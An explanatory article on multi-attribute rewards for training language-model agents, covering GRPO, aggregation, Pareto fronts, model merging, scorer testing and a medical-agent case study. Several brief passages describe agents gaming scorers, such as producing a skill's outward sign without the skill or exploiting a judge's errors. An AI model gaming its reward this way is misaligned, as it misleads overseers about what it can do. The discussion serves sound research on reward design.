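# Multi-attribute and multi-objective rewards for training agents on tasks that need several skills

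## How an agent learns from a reward, and what one number leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns from scores on its own behaviour. The agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to teach models mathematics and programming, and to train them for longer jobs that involve outside tools such as search engines and databases.

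Longer jobs call for several skills. An agent that handles refund requests for a shop has to find the relevant facts, operate the shop's software, reach the right decision and explain it to the customer. Developers can score each of these separately, but standard training algorithms take one number per attempt, so developers usually add the scores up. Multi-attribute (or multi-objective) methods keep the scores separate for longer, or combine them in some way other than adding. Whether these methods are worth the extra work depends on what information is lost by adding the scores, which depends on how the training algorithm uses the total.

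### Policy, attempt and reward

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, given the text so far. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) maps this onto classical reinforcement learning theory, with the text so far as the "state", the next token as the "action", and the whole run from prompt to final token as the "trajectory". When an agent uses tools, its trajectory alternates between the model's own text and what the tools return. Researchers also call a trajectory a "rollout" or, more plainly, an "attempt".

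The reward for an attempt can come from a program that checks the answer, a reward model (a second network, trained on people's comparisons of answers), or a judge (a language model that reads the attempt and scores it). The reward often arrives once, at the end, and covers everything the agent did. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the attempts the policy might make, each weighted by its probability.

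### From a reward to an update

Nobody can list every possible attempt, so the algorithm works from a sample. For each sampled attempt, a policy-gradient method computes the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers) to make that attempt more probable. It multiplies each direction by a weight that it derives from the reward, and moves the parameters along the average:

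update = average over attempts of [ weight × ∇ log π(attempt) ]

Here π(attempt) is the probability that the policy gives to the agent's own tokens in the attempt, and ∇ log π is the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The formula has no term for how the tools behave, because the model's parameters don't affect how a database responds to a given query, so the algorithm needs only the attempts and their weights.

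So the reward affects learning only through the weight. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) call this weight the gradient coefficient and use it to compare training methods. When a model trains on example texts, the coefficient is 1 for every token. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where the model trains on its own successful answers, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning also allows negative coefficients, which make the model less likely to repeat an attempt.

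The raw reward is a poor weight for updates. If every attempt at a task earns between 7 and 9 points, training makes all of them more likely, the worst nearly as much as the best. With enough samples the model would still learn to favour the better ones, but the updates would be very noisy. Methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward and use the result, called the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method in early training from human feedback, gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which uses the text so far to predict the reward to come. The critic has to be about as large as the model itself, and according to Shen and colleagues it roughly doubles the memory and computation needed.

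Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does away with the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares them with one another:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Every token in the attempt receives the same advantage. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 attempts per question, though groups of 8 or 16 are now standard. The full algorithm also limits how strongly an update can respond to any one sample and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither safeguard adds information about the scores.

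GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group, so a group in which all the scores are equal produces no update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that for pass-or-fail rewards, the update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction of the passing attempts and that of the failing ones. The standard deviation is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when all the attempts pass or all fail. From solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

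### Four attempts at one task

Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts at the same request, and a checker marks each attempt pass (1) or fail (0) on three attributes: whether the agent gathered the information it needed, whether it used its tools properly, and whether it decided the case correctly. The three marks form the attempt's reward vector.

| Attempt | Gathered information | Used tools | Decided correctly | Total | GRPO advantage |
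|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The mean total is 1.5. Each attempt lies half a point from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages come out at +1 and −1. (This is the population standard deviation. Some software uses the sample version, which divides by one less than the group size and would give ±0.87. Nothing below turns on the choice.)

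A and B receive the same advantage, although only B decided the case correctly. A read the right records and operated the software without error, but then gave the customer the wrong answer. The update reinforces the tokens of that answer as strongly as those of B's correct one. Because the totals take only two values, Bay and Yearick's identity applies, and the update is 0.5 × (the average direction of A and B − the average direction of C and D), with no separate term for deciding the case correctly.

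Training on the total still rewards correct decisions, because each one adds a point and attempts that contain one tend to score higher. In this group, the single attempt with a correct decision has an advantage of +1, while the three without one average −1/3. Over thousands of groups, a policy can learn to decide well from such differences in the totals alone. But the signal is indirect and can be absent from a small group. Here, gathering information gets no net push, because one of the two attempts that did it becomes more likely and the other less likely, and the same is true of the two that did not. The algorithm has to separate the skills statistically over many attempts, even though the checker had already scored them separately.

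### Why the update cannot depend on what the total hides

Aggregation is the step that turns a reward vector into one number. Adding is the simplest rule, but the argument works for any rule.

In a group of G attempts, attempt i has the reward vector rᵢ, which the aggregation rule f turns into the total sᵢ = f(rᵢ). The algorithm computes every advantage from the totals s₁, …, s_G alone, and the direction ∇ log π for each attempt depends only on the attempt's text and the current parameters. The reward vectors therefore affect the update only through the totals, so replacing r₁ with any other vector r₁′ for which f(r₁′) = f(r₁) leaves the update unchanged. For example, if the checker had marked A as (0,1,1) instead of (1,1,0), the training step would have produced identical parameters.

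*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on training models to describe images, scores each caption on accuracy, coverage and quality of language. It proves that when GRPO uses a weighted sum of continuous scores as its reward, any two sets of scores with the same sum have the same effect on training.

A single total loses more detail as the number of attributes grows. Three pass-or-fail marks can form eight different vectors but only four totals, and three of the eight vectors share the total of 2. Ten marks can form 1,024 vectors but only eleven totals, and 252 of those vectors add up to 5. Ties can also keep the model from learning from a whole group of attempts. If three attempts score (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), each fails at a different skill, but the model learns nothing from them because all the totals equal 2.

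Unequal weights solve part of this problem. With weights of 1 for gathering information, 2 for using tools and 4 for deciding, all eight vectors get different totals. The four attempts then score 3, 6, 1 and 2, and their advantages are 0, +1.60, −1.07 and −0.53. B now ranks well above A, which is an improvement if the decision matters most. But A's score equals the group mean, so the model learns nothing from its sound research and tool use. The advantage is still a single multiplier on the whole attempt, and a value of 0 gives no information about which skills passed and which failed. Weighting also can't keep totals distinct when scores are continuous, because a small loss on one attribute can always offset a small gain on another, whatever the (non-zero) weights.

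Changing the algorithm does not help either if the new one still learns from the total reward. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, would give A and B an advantage of +0.5 each. In PPO, the critic also learns from the total, so its predictions cannot distinguish A from B.

A and B should receive the same advantage if the developer values a point for gathering information as much as a point for deciding correctly. Most people who run a refund desk would not value them equally. For them, the sum allows unwanted compensation, in which points for one skill make up for failure at another, and the training algorithm has no information about their preference.

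### An older worry

The concern predates language-model agents by decades. In *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, Shelton (2000) wrote that merging several components into a single reward "can throw away vital information" and lead to incorrect solutions. His opening example is a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes for whoever is in the room. Its designers might set the reward to the number of people paying attention. A reward of 2 then leaves out which two people are watching, though the system has that information and needs it to learn anyone's taste. The system could learn from experience how the reward relates to the people watching, but Shelton thought it better to use that knowledge from the start. He added that keeping track of which reward belongs to which goal lets a developer change the goals' weights later without training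 again from scratch.

One of his simulations shows a different kind of failure. An agent moves around a small map with two loops that meet in the middle. One source gives a reward whenever the agent passes a door on the left loop, and another does the same for a door on the right. An agent that maximises the sum settles on one loop and circles it forever, because crossing to the other would gain it nothing. It has correctly learned to maximise the total, but the total is the same whether all the reward comes from one source or both contribute, just as it is the same for A and B. Shelton's method gave each source a limited number of votes over the agent's behaviour. The policy then picked a loop at random each time the agent reached the middle, and when he removed one source, the policy adapted without further training.

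These were toy problems, and Shelton was thinking more about rival users and goals than about the component skills of one task. But the same arithmetic applies to component skills, and the habit he criticised appears there too. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, reports that work with several rewards generally adds them up and applies GRPO to the sum. Shen and colleagues call the limits of a single reward "structural rather than incidental" wherever a task has to balance goals that share no common measure.

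### What the overseer loses

The people who supervise a training run also lose information when the reward is a single number. They usually watch a reward curve, which plots the average reward against training time. For attempts A to D, the average total is 1.5, and one attempt in four decides the case correctly. Suppose that after some training all four attempts look like A, with marks of (1,1,0). The average total has risen by a third, to 2, so someone who sees only the curve would think the agent had improved, even though the share of correct decisions has fallen from 25% to zero.

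The remedy takes little work, because the checker has already produced the separate marks. The developer only has to record them before adding them up, then plot one curve per attribute. Liu and colleagues did this when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to call tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct; another, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the separate curves showed that the correctness reward rose as high as under their own method, but the format reward failed to converge. On a curve of the sum, which can range from −3 to 4, a complete failure of format would lower the total by at most one point and would look much like slightly weaker tool calls.

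Recording each reward separately is more valuable in large systems. Shen and colleagues cite the training report for GLM-4.5V, a model for images and text whose developers combined rewards from many domains. They found that a weak reward signal for one capability could disrupt training across the others. An engineer who saw only the total reward would notice the disruption but have to guess its source.

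Recording the vector does not change the training update, though. The algorithm still computes advantages from the total, so A and B still receive the same advantage. They can receive different advantages only if the calculation uses the separate scores, for instance through per-attribute normalisation, which rescales each attribute's scores within the group before adding them. An overseer who reads the separate curves can stop the run or change the weights, but every update between interventions still uses the total.

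## Deciding whether the skills can share a single reward

A total doesn't show which skills succeeded, but that matters little if an agent trained on one number still learns all of them. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that an agent maximising one scalar reward (a single number, not a list) in a rich environment will develop most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that tries only to avoid hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and some social skill to mislead thieves. These abilities don't need separate rewards, because a squirrel that lacks any of them goes hungry.

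AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, is an example of an agent learning several skills from a single reward. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately, with a different objective for each, and had trouble fitting the parts together. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. From this reward it learned all of these skills and how to combine them.

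Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disagree with Silver and colleagues on two grounds. They accept that a scalar reward can produce knowledge, imitation and basic language. But they argue that most real tasks involve conflicting objectives and that a weighted sum restricts which compromises an agent can find. They add that an agent that receives only the total reward has no basis for adapting when its goals change. Their second objection is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent, rewarded for collecting round pebbles, that learns to persuade people to help and eventually builds a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They want separate objectives for safety and ethics, so that human overseers can review and adjust the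 trade-offs an agent makes. They concede that this would not guarantee control of a superhuman system.

On capability, developers of language models have mostly followed Silver and colleagues. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that a single score at the end is still typical, and cite DeepSeek-R1, whose developers greatly improved its mathematical reasoning with such rewards. That is good evidence for mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer, though the models had also learned from huge amounts of text before they received any reward. The refund agent, however, can reach the right decision and explain it badly, and a reward for the decision alone would be the same whether the explanation was good or bad. A developer therefore has to ask whether one number can express the whole goal.

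### Which goals a single reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action. A developer might specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each of these formats can describe tasks that no Markov reward can express. Suppose an agent moves between two situations, has the same two actions in both, and should take a different action in each. Two policies do this, and for both to be optimal, both actions must be equally good in both situations. An agent that always repeats the same action then does just as well. For the same reason, a reward that scored each sentence of a letter in isolation could not enforce consistent spelling.

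Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and under nearly every experimental setting, some of the sets could not be expressed with a single reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete model of a finite environment, and no such model exists for an agent that talks to customers.

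Language-model agents largely escape this limit. Their state is the whole text so far, so a reward at the end can depend on everything in the attempt, including whether the spelling was consistent. Other limits remain. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history records what the agent observed and did. They prove that a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

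- Completeness: given any two options, the developer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
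- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and they guarantee a numerical score for every complete history. The fifth allows that score to be broken down into Markov rewards for single steps. If an agent receives one score per attempt, only the first four need to hold.

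Developers can have reasonable goals that violate these four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that relying on a scalar reward means giving up incomparable goals, because completeness rules them out. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. If the refund agent must never raise the chance of leaking a card number, however much faster it becomes, then no gamble that includes a leak can be as good as a slow, safe attempt.

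Independence fails when a requirement applies to an average. In an example modelled on one from Bowling and colleagues, a developer wants the fastest policy that decides at least 90% of cases correctly. Policy A gets 90% right with a speed score of 5, and policy B gets 80% right with a speed of 9. The developer prefers A because B doesn't meet the requirement. Suppose policy C, which gets 100% right with a speed of 1, takes over half the cases from each. A with C averages 95% and a speed of 3, while B with C averages 90% and a speed of 5. Both mixtures meet the requirement, so the developer now prefers the faster one, B with C, and no fixed reward can produce this reversal.

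Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result about goals that rank policies by their average score on each attribute. A single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the averages gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out strict priorities, maximising the worst of the averages, and maximising one average once another has reached a threshold. The theorem concerns the whole ranking, and making one chosen policy optimal is much easier. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. But training rarely finds the optimum in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

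### What fixed weights cannot reach

If a weighted sum is the only option for goals of this kind, we need to know which policies maximizing it can produce. One policy dominates another if its average score is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, so any policy that scores higher on one attribute must score lower on another. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition. The Pareto front is the set of scores of all Pareto-optimal policies.

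Suppose the refund agent has limited time, and a checker scores it from 0 to 1 on gathering information and on explaining the decision. Only three policies are available. The researcher spends all its time on records and scores (1, 0). The explainer writes a good letter without gathering any information and scores (0, 1). The generalist divides its time and scores (0.45, 0.45) on every attempt. All three are Pareto-optimal because no policy matches or beats another on both attributes.

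Give gathering information a weight of w and explaining a weight of 1 − w. The three totals are then

researcher: w
explainer: 1 − w
generalist: 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45

The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the specialists wins at every weighting, and a developer can't find the generalist by trying different weights. If the generalist scored (0.55, 0.55) instead, it would win only when w is between 0.45 and 0.55.

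On a graph with one attribute on each axis, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), a paper on language models, describes maximising the total as sweeping this line outwards until it last touches the set of available scores. That last contact can be where the front bulges outwards, but never in a dent. The generalist is in a dent because it lies below the line between the two specialists.

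Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested scalarisation, which combines the scores into a single total, on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard task in which a submarine must travel longer to reach more valuable treasure. They used a version with a concave Pareto front and trained learners on 11 weightings, with ten repetitions. Across their experiments, learners that used scalarisation favoured certain regions of the front and often lost good solutions they had already found. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks several non-dominated options, learned much faster on the submarine task, but it stores values for every action in every situation, so it could not run on a language model. All the methods ended with similar hypervolume, a common measure of how much of the score space a set of policies covers, so a developer who looked only at that number would have seen little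 reason to worry.

### The average result and the result of each attempt

In the three-policy example, a randomised policy can beat the generalist. Before each attempt it tosses a coin, then acts as the researcher on heads and the explainer on tails. Its average score is (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the generalist's on both attributes. Qiu and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise, the set of achievable average scores is always convex, and weighted sums with all weights positive can find every Pareto-optimal policy. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise shows that randomised policies can reach fair averages that no deterministic policy can. Language models sample their words at random, so this result applies to them.

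A weighted sum gives the developer less control than it might seem to. With equal weights, the researcher, the explainer and every mixture of the two get the same total, so the reward doesn't favor the even mixture. If the weight on research rises to 0.51, the researcher scores highest. Qiu and colleagues point out this problem and therefore prefer a non-linear rule, which can make any chosen mixture score highest.

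The coin toss also lets down every customer. Half get a thorough investigation with no explanation, and half get a clear explanation of a decision with no facts behind it. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the developer means by a good result. Suppose an attempt is only as useful as its weaker attribute:

| Policy | Scores on single attempts | Average scores | Weaker of the two averages | Average of the weaker scores |
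|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Explainer | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Generalist | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The coin toss scores highest on the utility of the average result (fourth column), but the generalist scores highest on the average utility of the results (last column). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar case, in which a policy has zero utility in every run even though its expected return is 50% higher than another policy's on both objectives.

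In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give examples of when to use the utility of the average outcome and when to use the expected utility of a single outcome. A company that edits thousands of videos a day cares about its average power use and delay, so it wants the first. A patient goes through a treatment once and wants the second. The two are identical when utility is a weighted sum, so developers who add scores don't have to choose. Some problems involve both. For example, workers exposed to toxic substances are harmed by a high dose in one day and also by a moderate dose over many months. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time. A refund desk might similarly need to handle every customer's case soundly while keeping its average cost below a limit.

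This distinction settles part of the dispute over scalar rewards. If the developer cares about each attempt, one number can express the goal, because a program can use the weaker score from each attempt as the reward. Under that reward, the generalist earns 0.45 and the coin toss earns nothing. The weighted sum failed because it added the scores, and a different combining rule fixes this, at least in theory. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some non-linear rules failed in PPO, in one case because the updates became too noisy. If the developer cares about the average, a fixed reward may not be able to express the goal, because the value of one attempt depends on how the others turn out. For example, a slow, careful attempt is worth more when accuracy is at 89% than when it is at 95%.

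### When the weights are unknown or users disagree

Often nobody can say before training how to weight the objectives, or different users want different weights. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends that the agent then learn a set of policies, each optimal under a different version of the utility function. Someone can choose among the policies after seeing what each trade-off involves.

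The direct way is to train one model for each weighting. This is expensive, because small changes in the weights can produce very different policies, so the developer needs many of them. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a cheaper way. They trained one specialist per reward, all starting from the same pre-trained model, and then averaged the specialists' parameters. With two specialists the merged model is

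θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists of parameters and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Two training runs thus give a whole range of models, and a user can move λ without further training.

Averaging the parameters of two networks does not obviously produce a working network. The method assumes that the merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the specialists' scores, weighted in the same way as their parameters. Rame and colleagues found that this assumption held when the specialists shared a pre-trained starting point, which keeps their parameters close together. Earlier work had found that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

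They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, with one reward for the completeness of a summary and another for its factual accuracy. The merged models came close to models trained separately for each weighting. Measured by the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, merging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while separate training scored 0.340 and 1.186. With two rewards, merging is therefore a good alternative to training a model for each weighting. But the comparison was with models trained on weighted sums of the rewards, so it doesn't show that merging can find a policy like the generalist.

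Another option is to train a single model that takes the weights as an input alongside the task and learns to respond to many weightings. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that the standard objective is the expected return over these weightings. A model can do well on that average and still serve some users badly, so the paper proposes choosing the training weights adversarially instead. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies of this type, the policies missed parts of Pareto fronts that had dents and gaps, settled on local optima, and struggled when one objective rarely gave rewards. Rare rewards are a concern for agents because an agent may get no reward for a hard skill during most of training.

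By 2026 researchers were using rewarded soups as a baseline. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), for instance, compares a method that learns its weights with both merging and fixed weights, on Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) provides a broader comparison on language models. It evolves mixtures of specialist models and picks the best match for each weighting. The scores below are weighted totals, with each reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

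| Task and weights | Merged specialists | One model per weighting | Weights as input | Specialists combined while writing | *Evolutionary Soups* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver (0, 1) | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Summary (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Assistant (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

No method scores best in every row, and the first row is a reason to distrust large gaps. With weights of (0, 1), the merged model is the specialist for the second reward, and the separately trained model also learns only from that reward. They should score about the same, yet one gets 0.96 and the other 0.65. The difference must come from variation between training runs, and most of the methods had only one run. The test also measures success by a weighted total, on which one of the specialists always beats the generalist, so a method that found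 the generalist would get no credit for it.

### Every update is still a single direction

A sceptic could reply that all of these methods aggregate anyway. A model has one set of parameters and each update moves it in one direction, so at some point the separate scores have to merge. That is true, and in one common case it means that keeping them apart gains nothing. Suppose a developer computes a separate update for each attribute k and then adds the updates with fixed weights wₖ. If rᵢₖ is the score of attempt i on attribute k, then

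Σₖ wₖ (Σᵢ rᵢₖ ∇ log π(attempt i)) = Σᵢ (Σₖ wₖ rᵢₖ) ∇ log π(attempt i)

The right-hand side is the ordinary update from the weighted total. Subtracting each attribute's group mean first makes no difference, because that step is linear too.

The separate scores change the update only if a non-linear step comes before the addition, such as per-attribute normalisation or choosing the weights after comparing the attributes' directions. In a model with only two parameters, suppose information-gathering improves fastest in the direction (4, 1) and explanation in the direction (−2, 1). A small step along their sum, (2, 2), improves information-gathering but makes explanation worse. Weights of ⅓ and ⅔ give the direction (0, 1), which improves both. A developer needs the separate scores to find those weights.

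Training may eventually reach a policy from which no update direction improves every attribute. Such a policy is Pareto-stationary, and *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) notes that every Pareto-optimal policy has this property. Any further gain on one skill then lowers performance on another, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Comparing update directions does not make that decision. According to *SURF* (2026), methods that rely on this comparison typically end each run at one such policy, which need not match anyone's preferences. The decision does not have to come before training, however. If training produces a set of policies, or a model that takes attribute weights as input, people can choose the trade-off after seeing what the agent can do.

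### When one reward is enough

A developer can safely use a single reward if any of these conditions holds:

- The final outcome depends on every skill that matters, and a checker can measure it reliably. Winning at Go is like this.
- The attributes do not compete, so one policy can be best on all of them.
- The developer can state a fixed rate of exchange between the attributes, would accept any trade at that rate, and expects users to agree both now and later.
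- The developer cares about each attempt separately and can rank complete attempts from best to worst, including gambles between them. The reward is then one number, though it may not be a sum.

The second condition is easy to overlook, but a developer can test it. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses a non-linear rule, which can reach into dents, to search for better agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions). On SecRepoBench, one of its benchmarks, the front contained two harnesses in early generations, and by the last generation a single harness was best on both objectives. A weighted sum with positive weights would also have ranked that harness first. For other tasks, a developer can check roughly by training a few models with quite different weights. The choice of weights hardly matters if the same model is best on every attribute. But if each weighting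 produces a different specialist, there may be a generalist in between that no weighting would find.

For the refund agent, gathering information and using tools can probably share the reward for a correct decision if the cases are hard enough that guessing fails. The explanation needs its own score because the decision can be right without it. If the shop also wants every letter to explain the decision clearly, the developer needs a rule that a correct decision cannot make up for a missing explanation. A limit on the average cost per case applies across all attempts, so the developer has to track it separately and adjust its weight during training.

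## Choosing the attributes and scoring each one

A developer who has decided to score some skills separately still has to work out what each score should measure. That takes four steps: list the skills the task needs, find something in the attempt that shows whether the agent used each one, choose a scorer, and test the scorer on cases where the right score is already known. For the refund agent, the first three steps might produce this:

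| Skill | Observable sign | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent opened the order, the payment record and the refund policy before deciding | Program that reads the log |
| Using tools | Its calls ran without errors and contained the right details | Program |
| Deciding | Its decision matches the one that experienced staff made on the same case | Program |
| Explaining | The letter gives the decision, the reason and the customer's next step | Judge with a rubric |

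A good sign of a skill is hard to find because an agent can often produce the sign without having the skill. For example, it can open the payment record and ignore what is in it. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for a medical agent by using simulated patients who withhold facts. One patient has swollen lips and mentions only that she takes a blood pressure pill. The pill, lisinopril, is the cause, but she names it only if the agent asks for the name. An agent that never asks has to guess, so a correct diagnosis is also evidence that the agent asked good questions. The refund developer could likewise put the deciding fact in a record that the agent has to find.

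### Three kinds of scorer

A program costs the least to run and scores most consistently, but it can measure only what someone can write as an exact test. It can also miss errors if the test checks the wrong thing. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the rate in the source data is 78%. A program that checks only whether the file exists would pass this report, and a judge asked for an overall opinion might pass it too, but a program that recalculates the rate would catch the error.

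A judge with a rubric can score qualities that have no exact test, such as whether a letter is clear. The rubric lists the criteria, usually with weights, and the judge marks each one as met or not met, or grades it. Scoring each attempt takes at least one call to a language model. The judge also makes mistakes, and an agent in training can learn to exploit them.

The third option is a reward model with one output per attribute. Developers train it on people's ratings of each attribute, and it scores an attempt on all of them in one pass. It takes less compute to run than a large judge, but adding an attribute requires new ratings and more training. If the raters gave high marks on every attribute to answers they liked, the scores will rise and fall together, and separating them will add little information.

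Each of these scorers needs a way to report that it could not produce a score. In Reward Engine, each check returns a judgement and a receipt that records the evidence it inspected and whether it ran properly. The receipt distinguishes a violated requirement from missing evidence or a crashed program. If a fault deletes the refund agent's log, scoring the agent zero for gathering information would penalise it for a fault it didn't cause.

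### Testing a scorer before training on it

The scorer can itself be wrong, for example by reading the wrong column of a spreadsheet. Feng and colleagues therefore test each set of checks on three types of labelled case. Control cases should pass, error cases break one particular requirement, and boundary cases are near misses. For the weekly report, an error case might be a copy with a cell edited so that the rate is wrong. Language models label the cases without seeing the checks or the result the test's designer expects.

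When a check disagrees with a label, the system proposes a repair. It accepts the repair only if the new version fixes at least one failure, stays correct on every case the old version got right, and returns a verdict for every case. It then freezes the checks while the agent uses them, so that scores can't rise because the checks changed.

These rules guarantee that no repair makes the checks wrong on a case they once got right. But "right" means matching the label, which may be wrong, so the rules also preserve agreement with wrong labels. The tests cannot detect a requirement that nobody proposed.

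On two benchmarks of office work and tool use, the finished checks did not reverse the benchmark's own grader's order for 82.3% and 80.5% of pairs of outputs, so they reversed nearly one pair in five. They were still useful for revising outputs and choosing among them. The share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the other. These figures compare the whole system with ordinary runs, so they don't isolate the benefit of testing the checks.

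Feng and colleagues did not use the checks to train an agent, which would be a harder test. When a scorer is used only to choose among a few outputs, its errors have few chances to matter. Reinforcement learning produces thousands of attempts and makes the agent more likely to repeat those the scorer overrates. A developer who plans to train on a scorer should therefore include test cases written to fool it.

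### A medical agent with 26 scores

ResidencyRL, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, is an unusually detailed example of separate scoring. Liévin and colleagues trained Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model, to act as a doctor in text consultations with simulated patients. A consultation can run to 60 dialogue turns and eight tool calls, through which the agent submits its diagnosis, treatment plan and notes. The reward covers six dimensions, divided into 26 smaller scores:

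| Dimension | Weight | Scores | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 3/9 | 6 | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety, overall quality |
| Diagnosis | 2/9 | 1 | Accuracy and ranking of the possible diagnoses |
| Intake | 1/9 | 4 | Questions about lifestyle, medication, symptoms and exposures |
| Communication | 1/9 | 3 | Building rapport, gathering information, responding to emotions |
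| Documentation | 1/9 | 9 | Accuracy, thoroughness, brevity and other qualities of the notes |
| Style | 1/9 | 3 | Natural questions, no repetition, a proper ending |

Nearly all the scores run from 1 to 5. The system rescales each to between 0 and 1, takes a weighted average within each dimension, combines the dimensions using the weights above, and multiplies the result by 3. The grouping stops the nine documentation scores from dominating the total. Raising one of them from 1 to 5 adds 3 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 0.04, to the reward, while the same rise in the diagnosis score adds 3 × 2/9, or about 0.67.

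The system then subtracts 2 points for inventing part of the patient's history and 3 for recommending a harmful treatment. A 3-point penalty cancels a perfect score on all six dimensions. In scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the system also subtracts 3 points for missing a warning sign or underestimating the urgency. Consultations of 30 turns or more lose between 0.1 and 1 point. The total penalty cannot exceed 3 points, so a second 3-point error doesn't lower the score further.

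Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is the judge. The developers split the criteria into eight groups and made a separate call for each. Each call includes the correct answers for the case and only the material relevant to its group, to keep a warm tone, for example, from influencing the mark for a drug dose. GRPO then trains the agent using only the total, a number between −3 and 3, rather than the separate marks.

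The trained agent improved on most measures. In 200 new adversarial cases, the share of consultations with a good diagnosis score rose from 81.0% to 88.0%, and the share with a missed warning sign fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. In 200 ordinary cases, diagnosis hardly changed (86.4% to 88.4%), but the score for asking about the patient's social life and habits doubled, from 1.31 to 2.64. The same rubric supplied both the reward and these figures, so they are mainly evidence that the agent learned to do well on that rubric.

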